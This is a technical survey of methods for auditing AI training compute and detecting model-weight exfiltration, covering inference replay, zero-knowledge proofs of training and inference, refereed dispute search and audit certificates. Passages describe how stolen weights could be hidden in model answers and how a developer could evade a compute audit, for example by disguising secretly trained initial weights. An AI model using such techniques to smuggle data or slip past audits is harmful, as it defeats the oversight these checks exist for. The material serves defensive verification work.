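If an answer has 100 tokens and the re-run gives each a probability of 99%, about 1.5 bits of the answer are unexplained. If the developer had replaced the answer with stolen data, it could have sent about 1,760 bits with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

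*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how small the unexplained part can be in practice. It considers an intruder who takes over a company's server and hides the model's weights in its answers. The method re-runs the model with the same random seed and scores how likely each token was. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with false alarms on about 0.01% of honest output. The 0.1 bits per token in the gateway estimate comes from this result.

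Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. The gateway estimate for a model of the same size is under three days, because the cluster in that example sends out much more text. An auditor therefore needs to know the total number of unexplained bits as well as the percentage.

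How much data a developer can hide also depends on how many outputs the auditor challenges. If 299 random outputs all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer has tampered with less than 1% of all outputs. But a developer that filled 1% of its answers entirely with hidden data would hide an average of about 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.1 bits that honest variation allows. If about 3,000 challenges all pass, the most it could hide this way falls to roughly 0.02 bits per token.

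The proposal offers three ways to re-run the work without exposing it. The developer can re-run it inside an enclosure that the auditor controls, the auditor can re-run it inside one that the developer controls, or the developer can use a zero-knowledge proof. So far the proposal is an architecture with a sketch of a prototype.

It adds to the gateway a way to describe partial success. The auditor can report that at most so many gigabytes could have left unexplained, rather than demand an exact match or accept a vague tolerance. The same calculation could apply to the output of a training cluster. If honest replays differ in the last bit of every weight, a developer could hide one bit in each. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that is about 51 gigabytes, enough to hold a second model with 25 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Making training reproducible would therefore also reduce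 how much data a developer could smuggle out in a checkpoint that looks normal.

### What the stronger protection costs

Much recent work still assumes that the auditor follows the rules. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about language models, is sound against a malicious developer, but it protects the developer's secrets only from an auditor that follows the procedure and reports the result correctly. Liu and Sharma assume a trusted auditor.

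Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* how audits of AI companies could work under the weaker model. Part of the audit team would read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

| | Honest-but-curious auditor | Malicious auditor |
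|---|---|---|
| Choosing records | The auditor draws them at random | Both sides draw them by coin flip |
| Auditor's devices | The developer trusts them to work as described | The developer checks everything they send |
| Reaching a verdict | The auditor reports what it found | Both sides' computers have to agree |
| Main costs | Staff time, secure reading rooms | Duplicate computers, storage, guards, inspections |
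| Readiness | Available now for reading records on site | Some parts exist, but nobody has tested a full system |

Cankaya thinks states and companies would accept a verification system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, so the stricter target allows about $30 million. In the gateway's worst case, the disks alone would use up most of that. The coin flip costs almost nothing, and a developer could reasonably ask for it even from an auditor it trusts.

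The extra money mostly protects the developer. It doesn't strengthen the auditor's evidence about the compute total, because an honest auditor would have drawn a random sample anyway. The auditor benefits only indirectly, if the developer opens its data centre to an auditor it would otherwise have turned away.

### Objections to designing for the worst case

Cankaya doubts that a defender needs to protect against every possible attack, even when facing hostile states. A state that has joined an agreement usually wants to stay in it, so it will attack the system only if it expects to remain undetected. That makes it a covert party, and the defender can add more means of detection until cheating is no longer worth the risk. However, a failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. If a state can plausibly blame a hardware fault, the threat of detection deters it less. It can also practise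 its attacks in secret on a copy of the system.

There may also be simpler ways to create trust. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a forum post about checking that GPUs run only an agreed language model, suggests having an American and a Chinese technician set up each GPU together. If each pair could set up ten eight-GPU servers a day, twelve pairs would finish a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in about 15 weeks. The two sides would still have to stop anyone from changing the software afterwards, but a developer that trains its own models changes its software constantly. The post questions whether anyone needs to verify compute through software alone between parties that trust each other so little.

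A system designed for the worst case may also collect more than a compute audit needs. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every piece of work, and expects a total in FLOP to be too coarse, because the treaty rules under consideration cover what models do as well as how large they are. But an auditor enforcing the EU threshold needs only the total, and permanently recording a company's traffic to get it would be very intrusive.

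Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and tightly restrict what monitoring devices can do. If a device can also enforce rules, for example by shutting down chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. These limits make sense even for an auditor that everyone currently trusts, because monitoring equipment can remain in a data centre after the government that installed it has been replaced.

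Strict limits also hinder an honest auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen an investigation when something looks wrong. An auditor restricted to random samples and fixed questions can't do that. If it notices that one cluster's logs always stop at midnight, it can look further only if the random sample happens to include that cluster. The parties could set aside part of the challenge budget for targeted questions, perhaps ten out of 300, and require the auditor to justify each one in writing. A malicious auditor would use all ten to seek secrets, so the answers should still come from the isolated room in the agreed format.

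## Proving facts about training without showing the records

Guarded clusters, isolated rooms and protected chips all give a checker a safe place to handle the developer's records. A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need for one. The developer keeps its records, computes a proof that they satisfy an agreed claim, and hands over only the proof. The auditor relies on mathematics instead of guards or a chip maker. However, producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation.

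### Turning training into equations

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, set out a typical procedure:

1. The developer commits to the training data, the initial weights and a description of the training program.
2. It draws each batch of data by an agreed rule. It can prove that every example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which ones it drew.
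3. For each training step, it proves that the update followed the declared rules. The proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, which link it to its neighbours.
4. It combines the proofs of single steps into one short proof for the whole run.
5. The auditor checks that proof against the commitments.

Step 3 is the hard part. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as a clock wraps around at 12. The developer must therefore rewrite each update as equations, called constraints, between such numbers.

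Suppose a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 0.237 and the learning rate is 0.01. Stored to three decimal places as whole numbers, the weight is 500 and the gradient 237. The update is 237 ÷ 100, which rounds to 2, so the new weight is 498. Proof systems have no rounding operation, but Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, found an equation that does the same job. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer shows that it knows a remainder r with

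2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

Here 2 × 237 + 100 = 574, and 574 = 200 × 2 + 174, so b = 2 works with r = 174. A developer that wanted b = 3 would need r = −26, which is out of range.

The range condition is essential because numbers wrap around at the prime. Without it, the developer could use the prime minus 26, which counts as the same number as −26, and prove the wrong answer. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs for machine learning had gaps of this kind and adds range checks to close them.

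Exponentials and similar functions would take many constraints, so the developer instead proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks such sums without making the auditor add them up. Suppose the developer claims that the committed numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It treats them as values of the formula

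g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The check then goes as follows:

1. The developer adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 8 and 9, and the auditor checks that they add up to 17.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say x = 10, where 8 + x is 18.
3. The developer sends g(10, y) = 32y − 7. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −7 and 25, and the auditor checks that they add up to 18.
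4. The auditor picks another random number, say y = 4, where 32y − 7 is 121. The developer opens its commitment to g at the single point (10, 4), which should also give 121.

A developer that claimed a total of 18 would have to start with a different straight line. Two different lines meet at most once, so at a random point the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the last step exposes. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. This simple version reveals partial sums such as 8 and 9, but zero-knowledge versions use random numbers to hide them.

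The auditor does little of the work, but the developer still has to process every term. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the developer also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and these values take up far more memory than the model.

### Proofs that leave the auditor nothing to ask

In sumcheck, the auditor sends only random numbers. The developer can generate these itself by hashing all the messages so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Changing a message changes the hash and therefore the next random number, so the developer can't simply choose the numbers it wants. The developer can then write the whole exchange as a single file without the auditor's involvement.

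The auditor asks no questions in such a procedure, so a malicious auditor can't misuse them. It would also find it hard to convince others that a valid proof had failed, because anyone else can check the same file.

However, the developer can now make as many attempts as it likes in private. In the graph example, a false claim had a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 rounds. That is low enough when an auditor watches every attempt, but a computer could make a million attempts very quickly. Non-interactive proofs therefore aim for a much smaller chance, typically around 2⁻¹²⁸. Their security also relies on treating the hash function's outputs as truly random.

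An auditor regains some influence if it can choose which claim the developer proves. In ZKAudit, the system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a user can send any function of the data and weights, and the developer proves that the answer is correct. They point out that the function could output the training data itself, in which case the developer might refuse to take part.

*zkLLMPoT* has a subtler version of this problem. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the text, so an auditor could submit a publisher's article and learn whether it was probably in the training data, even though the proof hides the weights. Fixing the claim in advance prevents this, as it does in a trusted execution environment.

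### Who generates the public parameters

Some proof systems need public parameters made from a secret. For example, ZKAudit can use KZG commitments, which require a list of encoded powers of a secret number s. Anyone who knows s can open a commitment to a false value and so prove false claims. If the developer made the list alone, the auditor couldn't trust its proofs. The auditor shouldn't make the list alone either, because in some systems badly formed parameters can cause proofs to leak the developer's secrets.

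The usual solution is for many people to build the secret together:

s = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each participant contributes one random factor and then deletes it. Nobody can recover the secret s unless all the participants keep their factors and cooperate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could reuse a list with more than 75 contributors, which is safe if at least one of them was honest. Two rival states could both contribute to such a list, and each would then need to trust only itself.

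Other systems need no secret. ZKAudit can also run on inner-product arguments, which have no trusted setup, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) avoids one when proving the outputs of a DeepSeek model. Avoiding a trusted setup looks like the better choice when the parties are states, although the resulting proofs are often larger or slower to check.

### What developers can prove so far

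In 2024 ZKAudit could prove the training of small image classifiers and recommendation systems. For the image model MobileNet v2, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Each extra bit of numerical precision roughly doubled the proving time. At the highest precision, the models' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of ordinarily trained models. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes per step for the image network VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT*.

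*VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to large language models, but only for a lightweight form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on one Nvidia A100. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

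Akgül and colleagues report only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but they don't give the size of the model, so it is unclear whether their method is faster. With a thousandfold overhead, proving the 68-day Llama run would take the same cluster 186 years.

For some kinds of model, the developer can prove facts about the finished model instead of repeating the whole training process inside the proof. Melissaris and colleagues do this for XGBoost, a method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The developer proves that every data point ends up at the right leaf and that every split is the best one available. For 100 trees, this took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast local network, and the two sides exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes. The proof is interactive, so it convinces only the auditor that took part. Sparrow, an older system whose proofs anyone can check,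 took three to six times as long on a simpler type of tree model.

A compute audit can't rely on a neural network's finished weights alone, because they don't show how many training steps produced them. *zkLLMPoT* proves only how well the finished model performs and doesn't cover the training steps. Proving the operations it covers took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But developers using different methods can reach the same loss with very different amounts of compute, so the proof is weak evidence of how much compute was used in total.

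### FlashProve and the cost of proving inference

Proofs of inference now take much less computation than they used to. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that a model with committed weights produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a 24-thread processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

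Proving with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks each token without randomness, so replies from an ordinary server may differ. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. An honest-but-curious auditor could exploit this just by timing the proofs, so a developer should release them on a fixed schedule.

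The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero knowledge, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

FlashProve shows that certain weights produced a reply, but it does not prove how those weights were trained. Training them could have taken 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if training could be proved with the same overhead, proving the 68-day Llama run would take another 13 to 18 years on the same cluster.

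### A design for frontier training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only randomly chosen parts of a run and using hashes to tie everything together. Their design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a private training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification gives the architecture, the number formats, the order of the data and the order in which chips add numbers. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
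2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification. This is the genesis proof.
3. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step and adds the hashes to a chain. A device on the links between servers separately hashes the traffic.
4. At the end, the auditor signs the last hash in the chain and reveals its seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
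5. The developer repeats the selected calculations on its GPUs and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a public program ran correctly on private inputs. The program compares the results with the committed hashes and recomputes a sample of them.

Without the network device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. But the device can't monitor traffic between chips in the same server, and nobody has yet worked out a standard way to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the specification.

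#### Checking the arithmetic that the chips did

Most earlier systems first convert a model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. To prove the GPUs' actual calculation, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and write constraints for the standard rounding rules. A multiplication and an addition together take about 90 constraints. The training run also has to be reproducible bit for bit.

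There is a well-known shortcut for checking a matrix product C = A × B, which is to pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. It fails for floating-point numbers because the two sides round in different places, so an honest result would usually fail the test. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recompute a random sample of the entries in C, normally 4,605 per matrix. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

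0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 7.9×10⁻²¹

The figure of 4,605 samples is correct, since it meets their target of 10⁻²⁰, but 4,583 would be enough. The higher number comes from the approximation ln(10²⁰) ÷ 0.01.

But 10⁻²⁰ is the error for one matrix in one step, and the auditor also has to sample a false step. If 1% of steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues identify missing the false steps as the main source of error.

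#### The running FLOP counter

For a compute limit, the developer adds a maximum total to its commitment before training. Each step proof then includes a counter:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof is valid only if the new total is within the limit. If the Llama run had 100,000 equal steps, each would take 3.8×10²⁰ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could not produce a valid proof from step 26,316 onwards.

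The counter calculates the FLOP in each step from the private specification, not from measurements of the chips. A developer could try to cheat by training a larger model than it specified, but the committed weights would have the wrong shape. If it added layers, the gradients would no longer match. If it ran extra steps, the network device would record more rounds of communication than the chain has entries.

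An auditor can detect undeclared data by randomly sampling training inputs and checking whether each one is in the committed dataset. If a quarter of the inputs are undeclared, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

#### What exists and what is estimated

Baker and colleagues had estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 5×10⁵. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 2% to 10%. Only part of that figure comes from measurements:

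| Component | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training reproducible | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Projected for software that still needs optimising |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated: 81 terabytes |
| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
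| Hashing network traffic | Almost nothing for the developer | Depends on a device that nobody has built to the required standard |

The two overhead figures differ so much mainly because the earlier one is for proving the training itself with existing methods, while the new one is for making a run checkable and then proving a small sample. The new figure of 2% to 10% includes about $326,000 for proofs on a $100 million run, enough for thousands of smaller checks but only ten full steps. Proving 1,000 full steps at about $14,000 each would cost $14 million, or another 14% of the run's cost. An auditor that wanted the one-in-23,000 error against every kind of cheating would therefore probably have to accept an overhead well above 10%.

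The reproducibility tests also didn't cover a common way of splitting each layer among the chips in a server. With that method, the available reproducible settings cut communication speed by 64% to 89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software to avoid the slowdown. Storage could also be a problem, because keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer would therefore have to recreate old steps from checkpoints or have each part of the run audited before deleting its data.

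They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which matter for current frontier models.

#### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a proof of backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in the backward pass, the riskiest item on their list. In one place they say that nobody has demonstrated such a proof with a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this conflicts with systems they cite. *VeriLoRA* proves a backward pass through models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the older system zkDL covers image networks with tens of millions.

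Their detailed description of the problem claims, more narrowly, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. This is consistent with the earlier work, because both systems use whole numbers and *VeriLoRA* updates only the small added matrices. The million parameters are a target for a first demonstration, in which the proved gradients would have to match the GPU's exactly. They acknowledge that a negative result would mean redesigning the protocol.

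### Which auditors the proofs protect against

All of these systems aim to be sound against a malicious developer. Their privacy guarantees differ more:

| System | What it proves | Auditor covered by the privacy guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Training of small image and recommendation models | Malicious |
| ZKBoost | Training of tree models | Malicious |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Performance of a finished language model | Honest-but-curious |
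| FlashProve | Inference | Any auditor that only reads the proof; timing is not covered |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled parts of a training run | Malicious, for proofs made one after another in a single audit |

The last guarantee is a goal supported by a proof sketch, and it doesn't cover several audits running at once. It also assumes the auditor doesn't know a secret key inside the network device. With that key, an auditor could guess what the traffic contained and test each guess against the published hashes. In the strongest version of the design, the auditor owns and installs the device. A developer facing a malicious auditor would therefore need either to control the key or to inspect the device.

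How the auditor chooses the sample is less of a concern with zero-knowledge proofs, because the auditor learns only whether the sampled steps pass. It could still try many seeds before committing to one, until it found a seed that picked the steps it was most curious about. That would be a serious weakness if the developer had to open its records.

### Runs outside the proof

A proof of training shows that the developer has a run matching its commitments. The proof would still be valid if the developer had also trained a larger model on another cluster, so ruling out undeclared workloads requires evidence about the chips.

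The proof can even leave out some of the compute used for the model under audit. The main design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues commits to the initial weights but doesn't prove where they came from. A developer could secretly train a model with 0.5×10²⁵ FLOP, declare the result as its initial weights, and start the counter at zero. If it then used another 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP, the true total would be 1.4×10²⁵, but the proof would support a claim of less than 10²⁵. Requiring the developer to derive its initial weights from a public random seed, and to prove that it did, would prevent this. The total would still exclude compute used to generate training data, although that compute counts under the Commission's rules.

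Proofs of inference could make a secret model less useful. A regulator could require every public reply to carry a proof that it came from the final weights of an audited run. This would prevent a developer from offering an undeclared model to customers, though the developer could still use it internally.

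## Settling disputes and preventing false accusations

A failed replay is harder to interpret than a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check again. If the replay produces weights that differ from the recorded ones, the developer may have lied, a chip may have miscalculated, or ordinary rounding differences may have exceeded the tolerance. The auditor may also have loaded the wrong software or be lying about the result.

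### Why a check can fail

Chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's training to it. In the paper's experiments, the weights drifted from the correct values while the loss stayed about the same. An honest developer can therefore unknowingly sign a log that contains an incorrect step.

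Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how often Google detected hardware faults during training. Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements, about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed a real hardware fault, which works out to 150 faulty steps per million. If a developer left errors at that rate in its records, a random sample of 299 steps would include at least one error about 4% of the time, and a sample of 3,200 would do so 38% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since Google counted only faults that looked suspicious.

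The first thing to do after a failed check is to have someone else repeat it.

| Cause | What independent replays show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | They agree with each other but not with the record | The error helps the developer, for example by hiding work |
| Developer's hardware fault | They agree with each other but not with the record | Errors cluster on a few machines, which may fail again in tests |
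| Rounding differences | They differ slightly from each other too | The gap shrinks or disappears on identical chips with deterministic software |
| Mistaken auditor | They match the record | The auditor's log shows a wrong file or setting |
| Dishonest auditor | They match the record | The auditor's log doesn't support its verdict, or it refuses to show the log |

Fraud is hardest to distinguish from hardware faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, all traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million, an error that a forger would be unlikely to invent. Meta now runs identical deterministic training on different servers and looks for checkpoints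 that don't match. An auditor could request this test for any server that the developer blames, although an intermittent fault may not recur. Some of Meta's investigations took days, so a developer's slow explanation isn't evidence of guilt.

A hardware fault changes the results of a step but not the number of operations the chips performed, so one faulty step hardly affects a compute total, whereas a segment the developer invented does. But an auditor that repeats a whole run can't judge the damage from the final weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that one corrupted gradient can affect the next update on every chip, and all later steps build on that update. The auditor needs to find the first step where the original and repeated runs differ.

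### Searching for the first disagreement

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how to find such a step with little computation. In its method, called refereed delegation, a client gives the same task to several servers. If their answers differ, a referee can work out which is right without repeating the whole task, provided at least one server is honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to training AI models.

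Suppose the developer and the auditor have each run the same million steps from the same initial weights, and the hashes of their final weights differ. The referee asks both for the hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee then repeats the test at the midpoint of that half, and so on. If the runs first differ at step 640,000, the hashes match at 500,000, differ at 750,000 and match at 625,000, which leaves 125,000 steps after three rounds. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 rounds are enough to isolate one step in a million.

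Both sides agree on the weights at the start of the disputed training step but not at the end, so at least one side's result must be wrong. The referee repeats the step from the agreed weights to check their results.

Verde reduces the referee's work further by searching inside the step, which consists of many operations such as matrix multiplications. Both sides hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against hashes they have already committed to. The referee has to repeat that one operation only if they disagree about its output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

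In practice, Verde has each side send up to about 100 hashes at once instead of halving the search range each round. Hashes are small enough to make this practical, and it cuts a million-step search to three rounds. To save storage, the parties keep only widely spaced checkpoints and re-run the disputed stretch to produce finer ones. With 100 checkpoints at each level, each side repeats about 1% of the run, which is about 270,000 chip-hours per side for the 68-day Llama run. If the auditor had replayed only a 1,000-step segment, ten rounds of halving would be enough.

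#### Overheads and the honest party

Refereed delegation at least doubles the total computation, because two parties run the same program. Verde also requires honest results to match exactly, so its software fixes the order of arithmetic operations. On an Nvidia A100, this made training a Llama model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer, and fine-tuning one with 8 billion parameters take 126% longer. Two parties training the smaller model would together use about 3.3 times the original computation. Arun and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

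Their software worked on only one GPU at a time, in 32-bit arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues have since extended the approach to the 48 GPUs that trained Open-1B. They hashed the model's full state at every step, which added about 6 seconds to steps that otherwise took about 22. Those hashes are public, so anyone who disputes a step can point to it directly.

Verde guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest. If both are wrong in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. If they collude, there is no dispute to settle. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which uses a referee to compare the quality of models, notes that two competitors may take the place of an honest party if only one of them can win. An audit could imitate this by paying a second auditor only if they overturn the first auditor's verdict.

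### Disputes when honest results differ

A search by hashes fails if honest runs differ even slightly, because the referee would stop at the first rounding difference. For inference, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far each operation's results may differ, with limits set at three times the differences measured between four types of GPU. When a challenger disputes a result, the search narrows to the first part of the computation whose outputs differ by more than these limits. This took 11 to 13 rounds of halving for models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations.

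To settle a dispute over the last operation, the parties can use either a worst-case limit derived from the rules of computer arithmetic or a committee that applies the measured limits. The worst-case limit should never lead to an honest party being convicted, but it lets some cheating through. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, attackers who stayed within the worst-case limit could force a wrong prediction in up to 12.6% of attempts, while they never succeeded under the measured limits.

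The measured limits also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model, but this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. At 0.3% per check, an honest developer would fail at least one of 299 checks about 59% of the time. Punishing a developer for a single result outside measured limits would therefore be unfair, though the result could justify a closer look.

### Convincing outsiders

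A referee can settle a dispute between two parties, but a record of their exchange is not enough for a court or the public, because either party could have made it up. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) addressed this problem for covert parties with covert security with public verifiability.

They add two algorithms to the procedure. When an honest party detects cheating, it runs Blame on everything it saw, which produces a certificate. Anyone can then run Judgement on the certificate, which returns either the cheater's identity or "none". The certificate must not reveal the honest party's private data, and the algorithms must have two properties:

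- **Accountability:** if an honest party detects cheating, Judgement names the cheater, except with negligible probability.
- **Defamation-freeness:** nobody can produce a certificate that makes Judgement name an honest party, except with negligible probability.

Disputes can be hard to settle even when both sides sign every message. A cheater that can't answer a question will stop replying, which leaves the other side suspicious but without a signed wrong answer to use as proof. The signed messages may also be useless as evidence unless the victim reveals its own secrets. In some procedures, a dishonest accuser could invent a false decryption key that makes an innocent party's encrypted message look incriminating.

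Asharov and Orlandi's solution is signed oblivious transfer. The party under test prepares signed answers to every possible question. The other party receives the answer to one question of its choice, and the party under test never learns which, so it can't wait to hear the question before deciding whether to stop. Each signature also covers the question's number, so a cheater can't pass off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Everyone has to register their public keys in advance so that a judge can tell who signed what.

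This extra protection adds little overhead. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) reduced that overhead to four signatures and a data table about 67% wider than in an ordinary covert procedure.

Public evidence also changes what a developer can reasonably assume about its auditor. *PRETTINESS* (2026), which describes a privacy-preserving system for managing people's attributes, says the honest-but-curious assumption may be too generous even for a reputable operator. It instead assumes that the operator won't cheat where others could prove it to a judge.

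### What an audit certificate would need

A signed log shows who wrote it, and a replay result shows what one auditor claims to have found. To give an audit something close to accountability and defamation-freeness, a certificate would need to contain:

1. the developer's signed commitment to its records, code, software version and chip types, dated before the draw
2. both sides' signed messages from the coin flip that chose the sample
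3. the developer's signed answer to each challenge, including the challenge's number
4. the auditor's signed verdict and replay log, with hashes of intermediate results
5. the referee's signed finding on any disputed operation.

Oblivious transfer isn't practical for checkpoints, because the developer would have to prepare terabytes of data for every step the auditor might choose. An audit would need a deadline instead, with a neutral register to record whether the developer answered in time. Before the steps to be audited are drawn, the parties could agree on a small allowance for missing records, to avoid punishing a developer for real disk failures.

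Signatures prevent an auditor from inventing records in the developer's name, but they can't protect an honest developer that unknowingly signed a faulty step. One remedy is to fail a developer only if the audit finds at least two wrong steps. At Google's rate of 150 faults per million, this would cut the chance of failing an honest developer on 299 samples from about 4% to 0.1%. It would also lower the chance of catching a run in which 1% of steps are false from 95% to 80%. The auditor would need 473 samples to get back to 95%, which would raise an honest developer's risk to only about 0.2%.

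The certificate also protects the developer from a false verdict. If the auditor signs a finding of failure and the referee finds the step correct, anyone can see that the auditor was wrong, though not whether it lied. To keep the evidence from exposing the model, the referee could publish only its finding, or the developer could prove in zero knowledge that the disputed operation was correct. The certificate would not reveal that an auditor had sold the developer's secrets after the audit.

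Someone also has to act on the evidence. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) describes a working example, Certificate Transparency, which helps people detect companies that wrongly vouch for the identity of websites. The system only records the evidence, but browser makers such as Google and Mozilla can then put the company out of business by no longer trusting it.

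### When the threat of punishment is enough

A covert party that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if detection probability × penalty exceeds (1 − detection probability) × gain. With a 90% chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs a cheater an average of $900,000, while cheating brings in an average of a tenth of the gain, so the fine deters cheating only if the gain is below $9 million. If the gain were $100 million, the auditor would need to catch more than 99% of cheaters, or the fine would have to exceed $11.1 million.

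The formula assumes that an honest party earns nothing and a cheater loses its gain when caught. Asharov and Orlandi's version allows for honest earnings:

detection probability > (payoff from success − payoff from honesty) ÷ (payoff from success − payoff when caught)

If successful cheating pays $9 million, honesty pays nothing and getting caught costs $1 million, this gives the same 90%. If honest work would earn $3 million, 60% is enough, because a cheater that gets caught also gives up those earnings.

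Yao and colleagues consider a provider that saves money by doing cheaper work and keeps the savings even when caught. They also allow for false accusations:

penalty > gain ÷ (detection probability − false-accusation probability)

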